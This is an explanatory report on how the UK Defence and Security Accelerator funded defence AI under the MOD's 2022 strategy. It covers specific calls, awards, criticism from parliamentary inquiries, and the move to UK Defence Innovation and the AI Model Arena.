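# The Defence and Security Accelerator in the UK's 2022 Defence AI Strategy

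## What the 2022 strategy asked of DASA and the Defence AI Centre

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) was the part of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that ran open competitions to fund companies, universities and other outsiders to develop ideas of military or security use. It opened in 2016, and UK Defence Innovation, a new MOD body, took over the competitions in 2025. In June 2022 the MOD published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the MOD itself. The MOD expected much of the innovation to come from university spin-outs and small technology firms, and DASA had spent five years dealing with such firms. Yet the MOD named DASA only three times in the body of the document and gave the larger role to the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), a unit that had been running for two months.

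### DASA before the strategy

According to DASA's 2021 to 2024 strategy, *Innovation for a Safer Future*, the idea of an accelerator for defence and national security came from the government's 2015 Strategic Defence and Security Review. The accelerator was part of a wider initiative. In the Ministry of Defence's brochure for the initiative, *Advantage through Innovation*, Defence Secretary Michael Fallon listed the accelerator alongside an £800 million Innovation Fund and a new research unit.

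Sources give different dates for DASA's launch. The Ministry of Defence's consultation outcome page, *Defence and security innovation*, gives 8 December 2016, while OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, gives 16 September. The December date is probably the one to use, because DASA's head, Anita Friend, wrote in its *Annual Review 2021-22* that it had been operating for 1,938 days at the end of March 2022, which puts its start within a day of 8 December.

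The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency, hosted DASA, but DASA worked for customers across government. It had placed staff with the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and Strategic Command, and with Defence Digital, which runs the MOD's IT, and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys its equipment. Its security partners included the Home Office and the Department for Transport. With their backing, DASA won £20 million from the Treasury and used it to open a separate call for security ideas in June 2021.

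In the financial year that ended just before the strategy came out, DASA assessed 761 proposals and funded 167 innovations, a little over one for every five proposals. It ran nine themed competitions, each seeking proposals on one stated problem with a fixed budget and deadline. It also ran six cycles of its Open Call, a standing invitation to propose ideas on any defence or security problem. The awards came to £36.2 million, or about £217,000 per innovation, and 63% of the money went to small and medium-sized firms. AI was one subject among many, and the successes DASA describes in the same review include a trailer hitch that couples itself to army vehicles and a faster way of decontaminating ambulances.

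### The strategy's objectives

In his statement to Parliament on 15 June 2022, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, procurement minister Jeremy Quin presented the strategy as a plan to change the culture of defence and speed up its adoption of AI. The MOD already had more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes, which it called a promising start, but it wanted a "step change".

In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) the department set itself four objectives:

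- to become "AI ready", which meant better skills, data, computing and policies;
- to adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
- to strengthen the UK's defence and security AI "ecosystem", a word that took in everyone from university researchers and start-ups to large manufacturers and regulators;
- to shape the global development of AI in favour of security, stability and democratic values.

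DASA's business belonged mainly under the third objective, and all three references to it stand in the chapter on that objective.

The MOD also divided AI by maturity. "AI Now" meant tools that were available quickly and needed little or no adaptation for defence, such as data analysis for finance, personnel, logistics and maintenance, or software that combines intelligence from several sources. Local teams were to choose and acquire these tools, with a preference for techniques that private companies had already proved. "AI Next" meant research into capabilities one or two generations away. Because the technical and policy risks were higher, the MOD expected to lead this work centrally, at least at first through its science and technology programme.

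In *Bright Prospects*, an outside study of British defence AI, Kenneth Payne (2022) considered the distinction important. He was less sure about the MOD's definition of AI, which covers any technology that lets machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. He wrote that this breadth allows flexibility but could make the reforms less coherent and focused.

The MOD did not assign DASA to either AI Now or AI Next. Its link with Dstl suggests the research side, but DASA also funded projects that fit neither label well, such as civilian products that work but need substantial adaptation before soldiers can use them. In 2019, for example, it gave the Scottish start-up behind the trailer hitch £99,000 to adapt its working civilian prototype for NATO vehicles. The two definitions would have given an AI firm in the same position little help in deciding which part of the MOD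 to approach.

### Who did what

The MOD stated that AI in defence had "no single overall owner". Head Office set policy and strategy, and its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which the MOD created in 2018, wrote the frameworks on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The DAIC led on research, development and technical questions. The DAU and the DAIC were jointly responsible for keeping the whole effort coherent.

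AI companies and universities could get research money from the MOD through Dstl as well as DASA. Dstl led the work on research and on AI Next demonstrators. When the strategy came out, Defence Online reported that Dstl had awarded a £7 million contract for AI experimentation to Kainos, a Northern Irish company working with the AI specialist Faculty Science and the defence consultancy Actica. Dstl's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* describes a new centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to study subjects such as war gaming, the limits of AI models and managing many sensors at once.

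However, the commands, other large budget-holders and individual equipment programmes remained responsible for most delivery. Strategic Command was to make the results work together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. This division of responsibility perhaps mattered most to suppliers, because a firm would eventually need a customer in one of these organisations, whoever funded its early work.

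The Ministry of Defence (MOD) required its commands, budget-holders, functional heads and "enabling organisations" to respond formally to the strategy within six months. A senior board was to review progress every year and oversee a refresh of the strategy after two years. The MOD did not name DASA among those required to respond, but DASA was a unit inside Dstl, so a larger organisation's response may have covered it.

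In 2026, the Ministry of Defence's leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in a letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. Each area of defence would again write its own plans in response. The leaders had also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line faster.

### The Defence AI Centre

The MOD gave the DAIC three functions: to champion AI across defence, to enable and coordinate the rapid development and scaling of AI projects, and to provide digital services, data and expertise that any part of the MOD could use. The DAIC was also to write practitioner's handbooks, a technical strategy with common standards, and a "concept playbook" of the uses of AI that interested the MOD most.

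Three existing organisations supplied the DAIC's people and leadership: Defence Digital, Dstl, and the Future Capability Group of DE&S. DASA was not one of them, although it had an indirect tie through Dstl. The centre was a federation with a small core. For example, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*, the Future Capability Group provided one of its portfolio managers, Hugh Woodward, to head the central headquarters and strategy team from April 2023.

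The centre reached what the MOD calls initial operating capability, the point at which a new unit can begin useful work, in April 2022. In May it gathered its teams to show one another their projects, including uncrewed ground vehicles and drones that could navigate more covertly towards a target. Defence Digital made the public announcement on 31 July in *The Defence AI Centre* (2022). The strategy is slightly inconsistent about the April milestone. One chapter records it as achieved, but another lists it among the MOD's immediate priorities, "with particular emphasis on establishing effective links to industry and academia". Most likely, the centre existed by June but its links with outsiders were still limited.

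Building links with industry and universities was to be a large part of the Defence AI Centre's (DAIC's) work. The MOD promised an "Engagement and Interchange Function" within the DAIC to move people between defence, universities and technology companies, and an industry engagement team in which civil servants would work alongside secondees from private firms. The DAIC was also to manage artificial datasets for developers to use when real military data was too sensitive to share. The MOD also planned a Defence and National Security AI Network, a forum for discussing requirements and procurement problems with industry and academia. Several of these tasks resembled DASA's existing work.

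### The passages on DASA

The strategy first refers to DASA in section 4.3, which covers how the MOD tells industry what it wants. The MOD said it already issued "regular themed Innovation Calls" through DASA, and listed these alongside a technology framework, an annual list of research interests, its science and technology strategy and a suppliers' forum. Including the calls makes sense, because a funded call is a fairly reliable sign of what a customer wants. The MOD then promised to build on these channels to send a "scaled demand signal", so that civilian investors would put their own money into AI that defence could use.

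The MOD did not say how many AI calls DASA should run, on what subjects, or with how much money. DASA's awards on all subjects came to £36.2 million in 2021-22, while the MOD valued the UK's AI sector at over £15.6 billion. Themed calls could show firms which problems mattered to the MOD, but their funding alone could hardly have shifted much private investment.

The second reference is in section 4.5.4, on "co-creation", in which government users and suppliers develop a product together. The MOD promised to "continue to exploit DASA's network of regional Innovation Partners" to help AI innovators understand and access defence opportunities. Innovation Partners were DASA staff who each covered a region, got to know its companies and universities, and advised them on their ideas and how to apply for funding. By the end of 2021 DASA had twelve, covering every economic region of England as well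 as Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They held or attended more than 200 regional events that year.

The undertaking was only to "continue", since the network was already complete. The MOD did not promise more partners, or partners with special knowledge of AI. DASA was also involved in the next item on the list, through its support for the regional defence and security clusters. These were groups of local firms and universities that the MOD meant to use increasingly.

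The third reference, in section 4.5.5, concerns young companies that need business advice and investors as well as research money. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) spoke of "exploring options to expand" DASA's Access to Mentoring and Finance service to do more for small and medium-sized AI companies. Only this passage of the three points to a change in what DASA offered. It is also the most weakly worded, because the MOD could keep the promise without expanding anything.

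DASA had already decided on its own to expand. Its 2021 strategy called for a larger mentoring and finance team, and by March 2022 it had added innovation loans, a seed fund and a fund to help firms win a first customer. The MOD added the idea that AI companies might get particular attention.

In the same sentence, the MOD also pointed AI companies to the Defence Technology Exploitation Programme. The MOD did not connect this programme to DASA, but DASA counted it among the new services it was preparing to launch. Searching the strategy only for DASA's name would therefore lead a reader to slightly underestimate its part.

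The strategy's diagrams add little firm information. In the main text, the MOD describes its diagram of the DAIC and lists the parties the centre would deal with, including academia, industry, allies, the rest of government, and users such as AI teams and "exploitation hubs". DASA is not on the list. The document ends with four annexes, each a diagram. The last, on defence's national engagement over AI, is the most likely place for any further mention of DASA.

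The wording of these passages suggests that the MOD meant to keep using DASA as an existing channel, and perhaps to widen it. The MOD gave it no AI budget or target for AI projects. The missing budget does not by itself set DASA apart, since the strategy included no figure for the DAIC either. But the MOD gave the DAIC named functions, new teams and documents to produce, and gave DASA nothing comparable.

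The strategy also gave DASA no ethical duty of its own, such as an instruction to screen AI proposals. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), a policy statement issued alongside the strategy, set out five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The MOD meant its approach to cover all the AI it developed or used, which would by implication include DASA's projects. The strategy also included a separate list of expectations for suppliers.

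The MOD made the DAIC "the focal point for engagement" with the country's AI and wider technology base, putting it ahead of DASA in dealings with industry. It did not explain how the DAIC would divide this work with DASA's network of regional advisers, the Innovation Partners.

In practice, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) seems to have relied on the older DASA. On its web page, the DAIC told firms that it worked closely with DASA to find innovators in the UK and abroad. It referred questions about DASA's services, including some that the DAIC supported, to the nearest Innovation Partner. The DAIC also took enquiries through its own form, but said on the same page that it was still "working to develop" the AI network and the engagement team.

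## How DASA's competitions brought in AI from industry

DASA was already paying for AI before the 2022 strategy. Its Intelligent Ship competition offered £1 million and then £3 million for AI that could help crews run future warships. Army Technology reported a round of 21 DASA contracts, worth £2.1 million in all, for autonomous vehicles and systems that could cope with harsh environments. Until March 2022, three months before the strategy came out, DASA also took proposals for software agents that could defend military networks against cyberattack without human intervention.

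After the 2022 strategy, the DAIC also became a DASA customer. In spring 2023, DASA opened one AI call for the DAIC and another for Dstl's AI programme. The calls were of different types, which affected how firms applied and how much they could find out about the available funding.

### Themed competitions and Innovation Focus Areas

The Dstl call was a themed competition, with one deadline and a published budget. The DAIC call was an Innovation Focus Area (IFA), a topic of special interest to a government customer, which DASA advertised within its Open Call. According to DASA's *Open Call Innovation Focus Areas*, IFAs were often broad and stayed open for at least two of the Open Call's funding cycles. Applicants had to select the correct IFA number, which DASA used to send the proposal to the right part of government. A firm whose idea fitted two IFAs had to write two proposals.

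A firm that missed one cycle of an IFA could usually apply in the next, whereas a themed competition had a single deadline. IFAs also gave the customer some flexibility, because DASA could reword, pause or close them between cycles. For the DAIC's topic, however, DASA stated a funding limit per project but no total budget, so applicants could not work out how many projects it would fund.

### From the customer's problem to the contract

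The themed competition for Dstl was called "Scoping out the Grey Zone: Sub-threshold AI". It came out of a Dstl project on AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. One strand of that project dealt with hostile acts short of armed conflict, such as spreading false stories online. To illustrate the subject, DASA gave applicants an extract from a list of 57 such activities in diplomacy, information, military action and economics.

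DASA published the call, *Scoping out the Grey Zone*, on 4 April 2023, held an online briefing three weeks later and closed the competition at midday on 6 June, giving applicants nine weeks. In its standard terms, DASA (2026) welcomes submissions from companies, universities and public research bodies, usually without restrictions on nationality.

Most of the detailed rules are in DASA's competition document, *Scoping out the Grey Zone* (2023). Applicants had to use DASA's online service and could not include anything classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest level of government classification. They had to supply a costed project plan with milestones, the nationalities of their staff where possible, and details of any other recent government funding for similar work. They also had to be able to obtain export licences for what they developed. DASA asked them to complete a cyber security questionnaire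 before applying, but a firm with gaps in its security could still win funding if it agreed a plan to fix them.

DASA asked applicants who would eventually use their product and whether they had already talked to those users. During the competition, however, applicants could write to DASA only through its help desk or their local Innovation Partner. A firm with military contacts would probably have found the question about users easier to answer than a newcomer would.

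The first check was pass or fail. DASA checked whether the proposal was in scope, included the required plans and could be completed in six months, and whether the applicant accepted the contract terms without changes. Applicants also had to confirm that they had considered the MOD's ethical position on AI. Most of these tests concerned the completeness of the application more than the quality of the idea. DASA's *Assessment process and criteria* lists too little technical information, technology at the wrong stage of maturity, and using attachments to get around the word limits among the general reasons for rejection at this stage.

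DASA's pass/fail list for Grey Zone proposals capped their value at £300,000, but elsewhere in the same document DASA reserved the right to fund one outstanding bid of up to £800,000. Read literally, the list would have eliminated that bid before anyone assessed it, though DASA would presumably have made an exception.

Proposals that passed went to specialists from the MOD, including Dstl, as well as other government departments and the front-line commands. They assessed each proposal under three headings:

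- desirability, or whether the idea would meet a real defence or security need;
- feasibility, or whether the work was technically achievable;
- viability, or whether the applicant had a credible plan and price for delivering it.

DASA did not publish a scoring scale in the Grey Zone document, and applicants could not see or answer the assessors' recommendations. In a later DASA competition, *Novel Disruptive Science Impacting Future Defence and Security*, assessors marked each proposal from 1 to 10 in each of three categories and wrote comments to justify their marks.

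DASA made the final choice at an internal meeting, the Decision Conference, where it considered the assessors' assessments together with the budget and "wider strategic considerations". A good proposal could therefore fail because the money had run out or because it duplicated something else. Unsuccessful applicants received brief feedback.

DASA could keep a good proposal in reserve in case more money became available, as happened in other competitions. A notice on the government's contracts website, Contracts Finder (2022), records a £115,396 DASA contract with the firm Uplift360, whose proposal DASA had first classed as "fundable not funded". The competition closed in October 2021, and the contract began in November 2022. A small firm might struggle to keep a team together for that long on the chance of an award.

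After deciding to fund a project, DASA still had to confirm the firm's cyber security before a contract was in place. It could also run checks on the firm's staff, which might take up to six weeks for people from outside the UK. Once the contract was in place, DASA gave each project a manager and a technical contact. It also promised to publish the project's title, the supplier's name, the amount and the dates.

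### "Artificial Intelligence for Defence"

DASA launched the DAIC's topic in March 2023. Defence Online reported at the time that DASA wanted ideas that applied AI to defence problems or removed common obstacles to using it. The official text is in DASA's *Past Innovation Focus Areas* as IFA039. The topic is sometimes misidentified as IFA028, which was the earlier call for cyber-defence agents.

The scope was very wide. DASA listed logistics, the analysis of operational data, teams of people and machines, faster military decisions and the efficient running of the MOD, and said the list was not complete. The obstacles were more specific and included managing data, sharing AI models between systems, running AI on equipment in the field, and developing AI with unclassified material for use on classified systems. Applicants had to identify a defence use for their idea, but did not need a military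 user to have asked for it.

DASA limited each project to £150,000 and nine months. It wanted the technology to finish at about level 4 to 6 on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven in use). Those levels range from a working laboratory version to a prototype tested in fairly realistic conditions.

DASA excluded finished commercial products, off-the-shelf demonstrations without a new use, and work that someone else was likely to pay for, so it did not want the ready-made tools that the MOD called "AI Now" in the strategy. But nine months was short for the longer-term research of "AI Next". The IFA seems to have suited firms with technology that partly worked and needed adapting for defence.

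The conditions on data and software were probably harder for many AI firms than the funding limit. Applicants had to work without classified MOD data, even if the finished system would need it, and explain how they would deal with the difference. They also had to deliver their code, a demonstration, and any data others would need to use the code or learn to use it. Firms could declare restrictions on that data and on third-party software, but had to state how these would limit the MOD's use.

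DASA said the DAIC's partners across defence, including the military commands, would help choose the projects. This could have been useful to applicants, since the commands were also potential customers. DASA did not explain how much weight the partners' views would carry against those of its own assessors.

The call started awkwardly because DASA was replacing its online submission service. On its Open Call page, DASA (2018) postponed the service's reopening from 16 March to 29 March and offered forms for firms to fill in offline in the meantime. For the second cycle, it revised the IFA's scope to account for other AI competitions, so that applicants would choose the most suitable one. It then made the third cycle the last, with a closing date of 5 September 2023. The IFA had been open for between five and six months, one cycle more than the minimum.

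### The Grey Zone competition

The Grey Zone call had a much narrower subject. DASA named Dstl as the funder in its launch announcement, *Using AI to Scope out the Grey Zone*. The call's three challenges followed the order in which an analyst might work through an incident.

The first was to spot hostile activity. DASA's examples included detecting faked media, following the spread of an adversary's stories through news and social media, and examining supply chains. The second was to work out who was responsible and what they wanted, for instance with AI methods that look for causes instead of just correlations. The third was to suggest and evaluate responses. DASA considered this the most demanding, because any uncertainty about what had happened and who had done it would carry over into the advice.

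DASA had £800,000 for all of this, excluding VAT, and expected to fund several projects of up to £300,000 each. That was not enough for a £300,000 project on each of the three challenges, but it would have covered three projects at £217,000, DASA's average award in 2021-22. DASA also had the right to fund a single large bid instead.

The whole budget was about 2% of what DASA awarded in 2021-22, and a fifth of the £4 million for the two phases of Intelligent Ship. This was reasonable for comparing a few early ideas but too little to build up a group of specialist suppliers, especially as DASA did not guarantee a second phase and said it would open any second phase to everyone, including firms that had not taken part in the first.

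The timetable was also tight. DASA aimed to start contracts in October 2023 and required all work to finish by March 2024, which left about six months for the research. The process from the call to the contract would take about as long. DASA warned that approval from the MOD Research Ethics Committee (MODREC), which reviews research on human participants, could take up to five months. A project that needed this approval but applied only after winning a contract could have lost most of its research time.

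Firms also had to find their own data. In the frequently asked questions for *Scoping out the Grey Zone* (2023), DASA said it did not expect to supply historical training data. It allowed synthetic (artificially generated) data as long as applicants discussed its benefits and problems. The lack of supplied data was a serious limitation for the second challenge in particular, because a system that attributes hostile acts needs examples where the culprit is known, and governments are likely to keep many of the best ones secret.

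DASA accepted ideas from early research up to TRL 6. But it ruled out proposals that used commercially restricted algorithms if the supplier could not later hand over the code to Dstl for further development. This was reasonable because Dstl could not easily build on software it could not inspect or change. The rule would have put off some firms whose main asset was a proprietary model, and probably others whose product depended on another company's closed model.

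### Who received the money

DASA's published data are not enough to establish who won either call. DASA produced a list of contracts for 2023-24, the year in which both calls closed. But according to its *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017), DASA changed the format of its data in June 2024 and republished them only from the last quarter of 2023-24. The new format gives a total for each competition, without the suppliers' names or sizes.

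The first release in the new format, DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for January to March 2024, has no line for the Grey Zone competition. It lists £86,000 for all IFAs together, but the AI topic closed in September 2023, so the money probably went to other topics. These figures do not show how many AI projects the two calls funded, what they cost, or what share went to small firms and universities.

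The information for the year before is better. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for 2022-23 lists the supplier, type of organisation, project title and value of each award. The Open Call produced 84 awards that year. According to DASA's labels, 57 went to small and medium-sized firms, 22 to universities and five to large companies, so the first two groups won 94% of the awards by number.

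DASA did not use AI as a category, so the only way to find AI projects is to go by their titles. Six of the 84 titles refer to AI, machine learning, or machine or computer vision:

| Supplier | Type | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Small firm | Physical patches that fool computer vision | £314,434 |
| Sheffield Hallam University | University | Software for imaging fingermarks | £309,629 |
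| Advai | Small firm | A "one shot" attack on computer vision | £296,415 |
| Smallspark Space Systems | Small firm | Faster design of solid rocket motors | £292,566 |
| Zest Consult | Small firm | Detecting objects in low-resolution images | £85,364 |
| University of Stirling | University | Augmented reality with machine vision | £66,040 |

These awards totalled about £1.36 million. Small firms received 72% of the money and the two universities received the rest. Advai alone won 45%, for two projects on how to deceive AI systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how widely DASA was spreading its AI funding.

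The count of six is almost certainly too low, because at least four other projects very likely depended on machine learning: automatic translation by the American company Lilt, the detection of small faces in video at the University of Glasgow, speech analysis for CCTV by Liopa, and a vision system by Vizgard that helps police drones avoid collisions. Including them brings the total to ten awards worth £2.45 million, about one in eight of the Open Call awards. All ten went to small firms or universities. Some titles, such as "Boreas" and "ACCOMPLICE", reveal nothing about the technology.

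The labels are not entirely reliable either. DASA recorded Advai as a "Micro SME" in one entry and an "SME" in another, which does not affect these totals. But in two of its themed competitions it recorded the University of Edinburgh as a "Micro SME", so a count of companies based on those labels would wrongly include a university.

DASA also funded AI through themed competitions whose stated subject was not AI. In a competition on missiles that communicate with one another, General Dynamics UK, a large defence company, won £199,113 for AI to help coordinate them. ISS Group won £75,000 for AI-based remote sensing in a competition on monitoring sensitive sites, and Aralia Systems won £67,691 to secure cheap surveillance sensors that use machine learning. A count of DASA's AI calls would leave out such projects, and an AI firm that looked only for calls with "AI" in the title would have missed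 these competitions.

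## What happened to projects after DASA funding

DASA's awards paid for a study, software or a prototype, but did not commit anyone in the armed forces to buy the result. A military command or an equipment team first had to want the product, find money for it and agree a new contract with the supplier. DASA's role was to bring the two sides together. In its December 2024 strategy, DASA explained that it matched outside ideas to the problems of government customers, rather than running its own fund as a commercial accelerator might.

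The MOD calls this step "exploitation", meaning that its people start using the result of the research. DASA asked about it before awarding any money. Applicants to the 2023 Grey Zone competition had to list the work that would remain after their contract ended. DASA's examples included manufacturing at scale, cyber security, and making the product work with existing equipment and in field conditions. Applicants also had to outline the next stages of work, but without costs. DASA could therefore fund a project without an estimate of the cost of putting it into service.

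### The route through Dstl and DAIC-X

DASA suggested that less mature Grey Zone projects could continue in Dstl's research programme. More mature projects could go to DAIC-X, the DAIC's experimentation hub, which was meant to get promising AI research into use quickly. DASA wrote only that there was "potential" for this move. It did not reserve money or places at DAIC-X for the winners, or explain how the hub would choose among them.

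A project that moved to Dstl would still be research and would need another transfer later. DAIC-X was closer to users because the DAIC worked with the military commands. But even after a successful experiment there, one of those commands would presumably have had to pay for the finished system.

Small firms could also reach the armed forces through a large defence company. DASA did not want Grey Zone proposals from organisations that refused to work with the MOD's strategic suppliers in later phases. A small firm's AI might then enter service as part of another company's product and would be hard to trace to a DASA award.

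### What became of the funded projects

DASA's funding lists show how much it awarded but not what happened to the projects. In May 2025, the Defence and Security Accelerator (2025) published a growth report, prepared by the data company Beauhurst, on the 461 small and medium-sized firms it had funded since 2016. About 50 of those still active worked in AI. After their DASA awards, 107 of the 461 firms raised a total of £592 million from investors.

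Beauhurst measured investment, jobs and economic output, but not how many products the armed forces adopted. Investment is a poor measure of adoption. For example, Osler Diagnostics, which develops a device that tests for signs of disease, raised £109 million of the £592 million, but this does not show that any soldier uses its product. Beauhurst also had no comparison group of firms without DASA money, so it could not establish that DASA caused the growth.

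A few DASA-funded firms reached military programmes with products other than AI. Oxford Space Systems, which makes satellite components, won a £975,000 DASA contract in November 2018. In March 2025 it gained a role in the MOD's Oberon satellite contract by partnering with Airbus. The growth report does not establish that the DASA contract led to this role. The link is clearer for Sentinel Photonics, which makes rifle-scope attachments that protect soldiers' eyes from lasers. *Small Business Saturday*, an MOD news release from late 2025, reported that the attachments were part of new KS1 rifles entering service.

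In the two publications, DASA and the MOD did not describe any AI project that had gone from a DASA award to a military trial or into service. Some may have done so without publicity, particularly if the work became classified. DASA said its funding had helped the AI firm nquiringminds win more than £2.31 million in security-related grants and contracts, but did not say how much came from the MOD.

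The closest case is Advai, which DASA awarded £610,849 in 2022-23 for two projects on deceiving computer vision. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, named Advai as the DAIC's partner in building a tool to test suppliers' AI models. Advai had already helped the Royal Navy compare models from several companies. The DASA projects are closely related to this work, since a tester needs to know how a model can fail. However, the announcement does not mention them, so it does not show whether the tool uses technology they developed.

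### Criticism of the MOD's record on AI

Adoption was already a problem before DASA's 2023 AI calls. In his 2022 study, Payne wrote that AI research was advancing faster than defence was adopting it. He expected money to be a constraint, because the MOD was also paying for new submarines, fighter aircraft and missiles while trying to keep a full range of forces. Some AI was already in service, and Payne gave the example of Brimstone, a missile from the large manufacturer MBDA that can search an area for a chosen type of target.

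Payne later advised the main parliamentary inquiry into defence AI. A sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee took evidence in early 2024, the general election interrupted its work, and the full committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025. The committee described a "say-do gap" between the MOD's statements about AI and its behaviour. It concluded that the MOD was good at supporting experiments and prototypes but struggled to turn them into widely used equipment.

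In written submissions, Mikolaj Firlej, of the University of Surrey's AI institute, and Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, had also told the MPs that very few small defence technology companies with DASA grants had grown to a larger commercial scale. The committee gave no success rate, so this is informed opinion more than measurement. But DASA partly conceded the point in its December 2024 strategy, where it recognised a need to improve "pull-through", the movement of funded ideas into military use.

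Witnesses gave several explanations. AI companies update their products in weeks or months, while traditional defence programmes run for years. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told MPs that start-ups needed regular work or cash to survive and that the MOD often moved too slowly to provide it. She said fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years. At that rate, most would close well before completing a path as long as Oxford Space Systems'.

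Keith Dear, who submitted written evidence, wanted the MOD to act as a first customer, which would help companies cross the "valley of death" between a working prototype and substantial sales. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain's Ten Year Rule* comments more harshly on DASA, arguing that such bodies should offer small firms a realistic way to grow instead of "false hope".

The MPs also doubted that the DAIC had enough influence. Its head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, and industry witnesses were unsure where the centre was based. The trade body techUK said it was unclear whether the DAIC could require the Navy, Army and Air Force to follow its approach. If it could not, DAIC-X could only recommend that a service adopt a system after a good trial.

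James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, accepted some of the criticism. He told the inquiry that the MOD was not at the highest level of AI preparedness in every area and that he wanted to "go a lot further", though he considered the rate of progress very good.

The committee recommended a fund, within the existing procurement budget, to scale up successful prototypes. The government formally replied on 4 April in *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, published by the Defence Committee (2025). In June, defence minister Maria Eagle (2025) accepted a separate proposal, from the government's Strategic Defence Review, for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament. Four months later, her colleague Luke Pollard (2025) reported good progress in another written answer, also titled *Defence*, but said the government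 had yet to confirm the fund's scope. A general AI fund would not necessarily pay to scale up successful prototypes, as the committee wanted.

### DASA becomes part of UK Defence Innovation

DASA became part of UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) when UKDI opened on 1 July 2025. According to UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, the merger also included the Defence Innovation Unit, the military commands' innovation hubs and the innovation team at DE&S. UKDI received a protected budget of at least £400 million a year, about eleven times what DASA awarded in 2021-22, but this budget covers the work of several organisations.

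*MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), a summary by the trade body techUK, places UKDI in the National Armaments Director's group, which also handles acquisition. That should help with adoption, since the people who fund prototypes and those who buy equipment now answer to the same director. The defence think tank RUSI was more cautious. In its *Same, Same but Different?*, UKDI comes under Strategic Command instead, and the word "umbrella" leaves UKDI's relationship with the other innovation units open to interpretation. RUSI argued that UKDI would need resources and a change of culture to differ from earlier attempts.

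The Ministry of Defence announced that UKDI would put over £142 million into drones and anti-drone weapons in its first year, almost four times the total DASA awarded across all subjects in 2021-22.

Applicants saw little change at first, because UKDI kept DASA's competitions and services running during a transition that it planned to finish by July 2026. UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI relaunches Security Open Call* (2026) announced larger changes that summer. Applicants now submit a short outline, and UKDI invites only those with promising outlines to write a full proposal. It offers up to £350,000 and expects a prototype at TRL 6 or 7, with a realistic route to operational use within two years of the project's end. Applicants can also include the cost of a testing and trial phase.

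UKDI funds a proposal only if there is strong demand for the idea, a condition the DAIC's 2023 topic did not have. The new rule should lead to fewer prototypes that nobody wants. It may also exclude unfamiliar ideas whose value users do not yet see, and finding such ideas was one reason for having an open call.

The relaunched call serves the Home Office and the National Protective Security Authority, not the armed forces. In late 2026, an AI firm with an unsolicited military idea had fewer ways to apply than in 2023. UK Defence Innovation's *Live funding opportunities* showed no Open Call accepting first-stage proposals, and UKDI was still developing a new way to receive ideas for defence. It had also paused its innovation loans, which help firms with more mature products. Themed competitions continued, but the two open to new applicants were on optical sensors and toxic gases.

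### The AI Model Arena

The DAIC now deals with AI suppliers more directly. It holds an annual event, DAIC Connect, and has built the AI Model Arena with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government investor. Suppliers use the Arena to test their models on military tasks. According to *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Arena went live in March 2026.

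The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The DAIC bases the tests on defence requirements, including JSP 936, the MOD's directive on dependable AI. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models. The best models go forward to the Defence Tech Scaler and the MOD's other innovation routes, where procurement teams can investigate them further. The MOD does not promise a contract for models that do well, and it still has to test a model more fully before deploying it.

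In a tender notice of 3 September 2026, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked for software to help autonomous drones recognise military objects while operating in a swarm. Suppliers had to register both with the Arena and on a list of approved suppliers run by Commercial X, an MOD team that tries out faster ways of buying.

In the first stage, from 16 September to 11 October, suppliers would run their models on a dataset for the task. Those who progressed would spend just over two weeks working with military users and increasingly realistic data. A third stage of further rapid development would follow in early 2027.

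In the Arena, the MOD judges a working model instead of a written proposal like those in the Grey Zone competition, and it supplies a dataset for the task. Grey Zone applicants could ask for government information, but DASA did not guarantee they would get it. The Arena's first two stages were to end eight weeks after the notice, whereas DASA gave firms nine weeks just to write Grey Zone proposals. But the Arena is less suitable for a university with an early idea, because entrants need a model that already performs well.

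The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce sponsors the competition and has a practical interest in the result because swarms are one of its four priorities.

### How far the changes help with adoption

The new arrangements are better at finding products that users want, and probably at reaching a first contract. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a review by the American think tank CSIS, describes a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI, which opened in April 2026. CSIS compares this with an earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a small AI firm's first contract would usually be worth far less than £20 million.

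The MOD has also made larger commitments. CSIS reports that 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British firms, have places on a £900 million framework to provide AI decision support for the army's ASGARD programme. But suppliers do not always receive a framework's headline value. Jon Parker, founder of the drone company Flyby Technology, told a House of Lords inquiry that his firm had joined a £90 million framework and then learned that the framework had no budget.

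The Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026) is the transcript of a hearing in June. Tom Redman, who runs the drone maker Evolve Dynamics, told the committee that there was often demand and budget, but that the process then stalled at contracting. Graham Booth, of the software company 2iC, said the MOD's direct spending with small firms had fallen in each of the last three years of published data.

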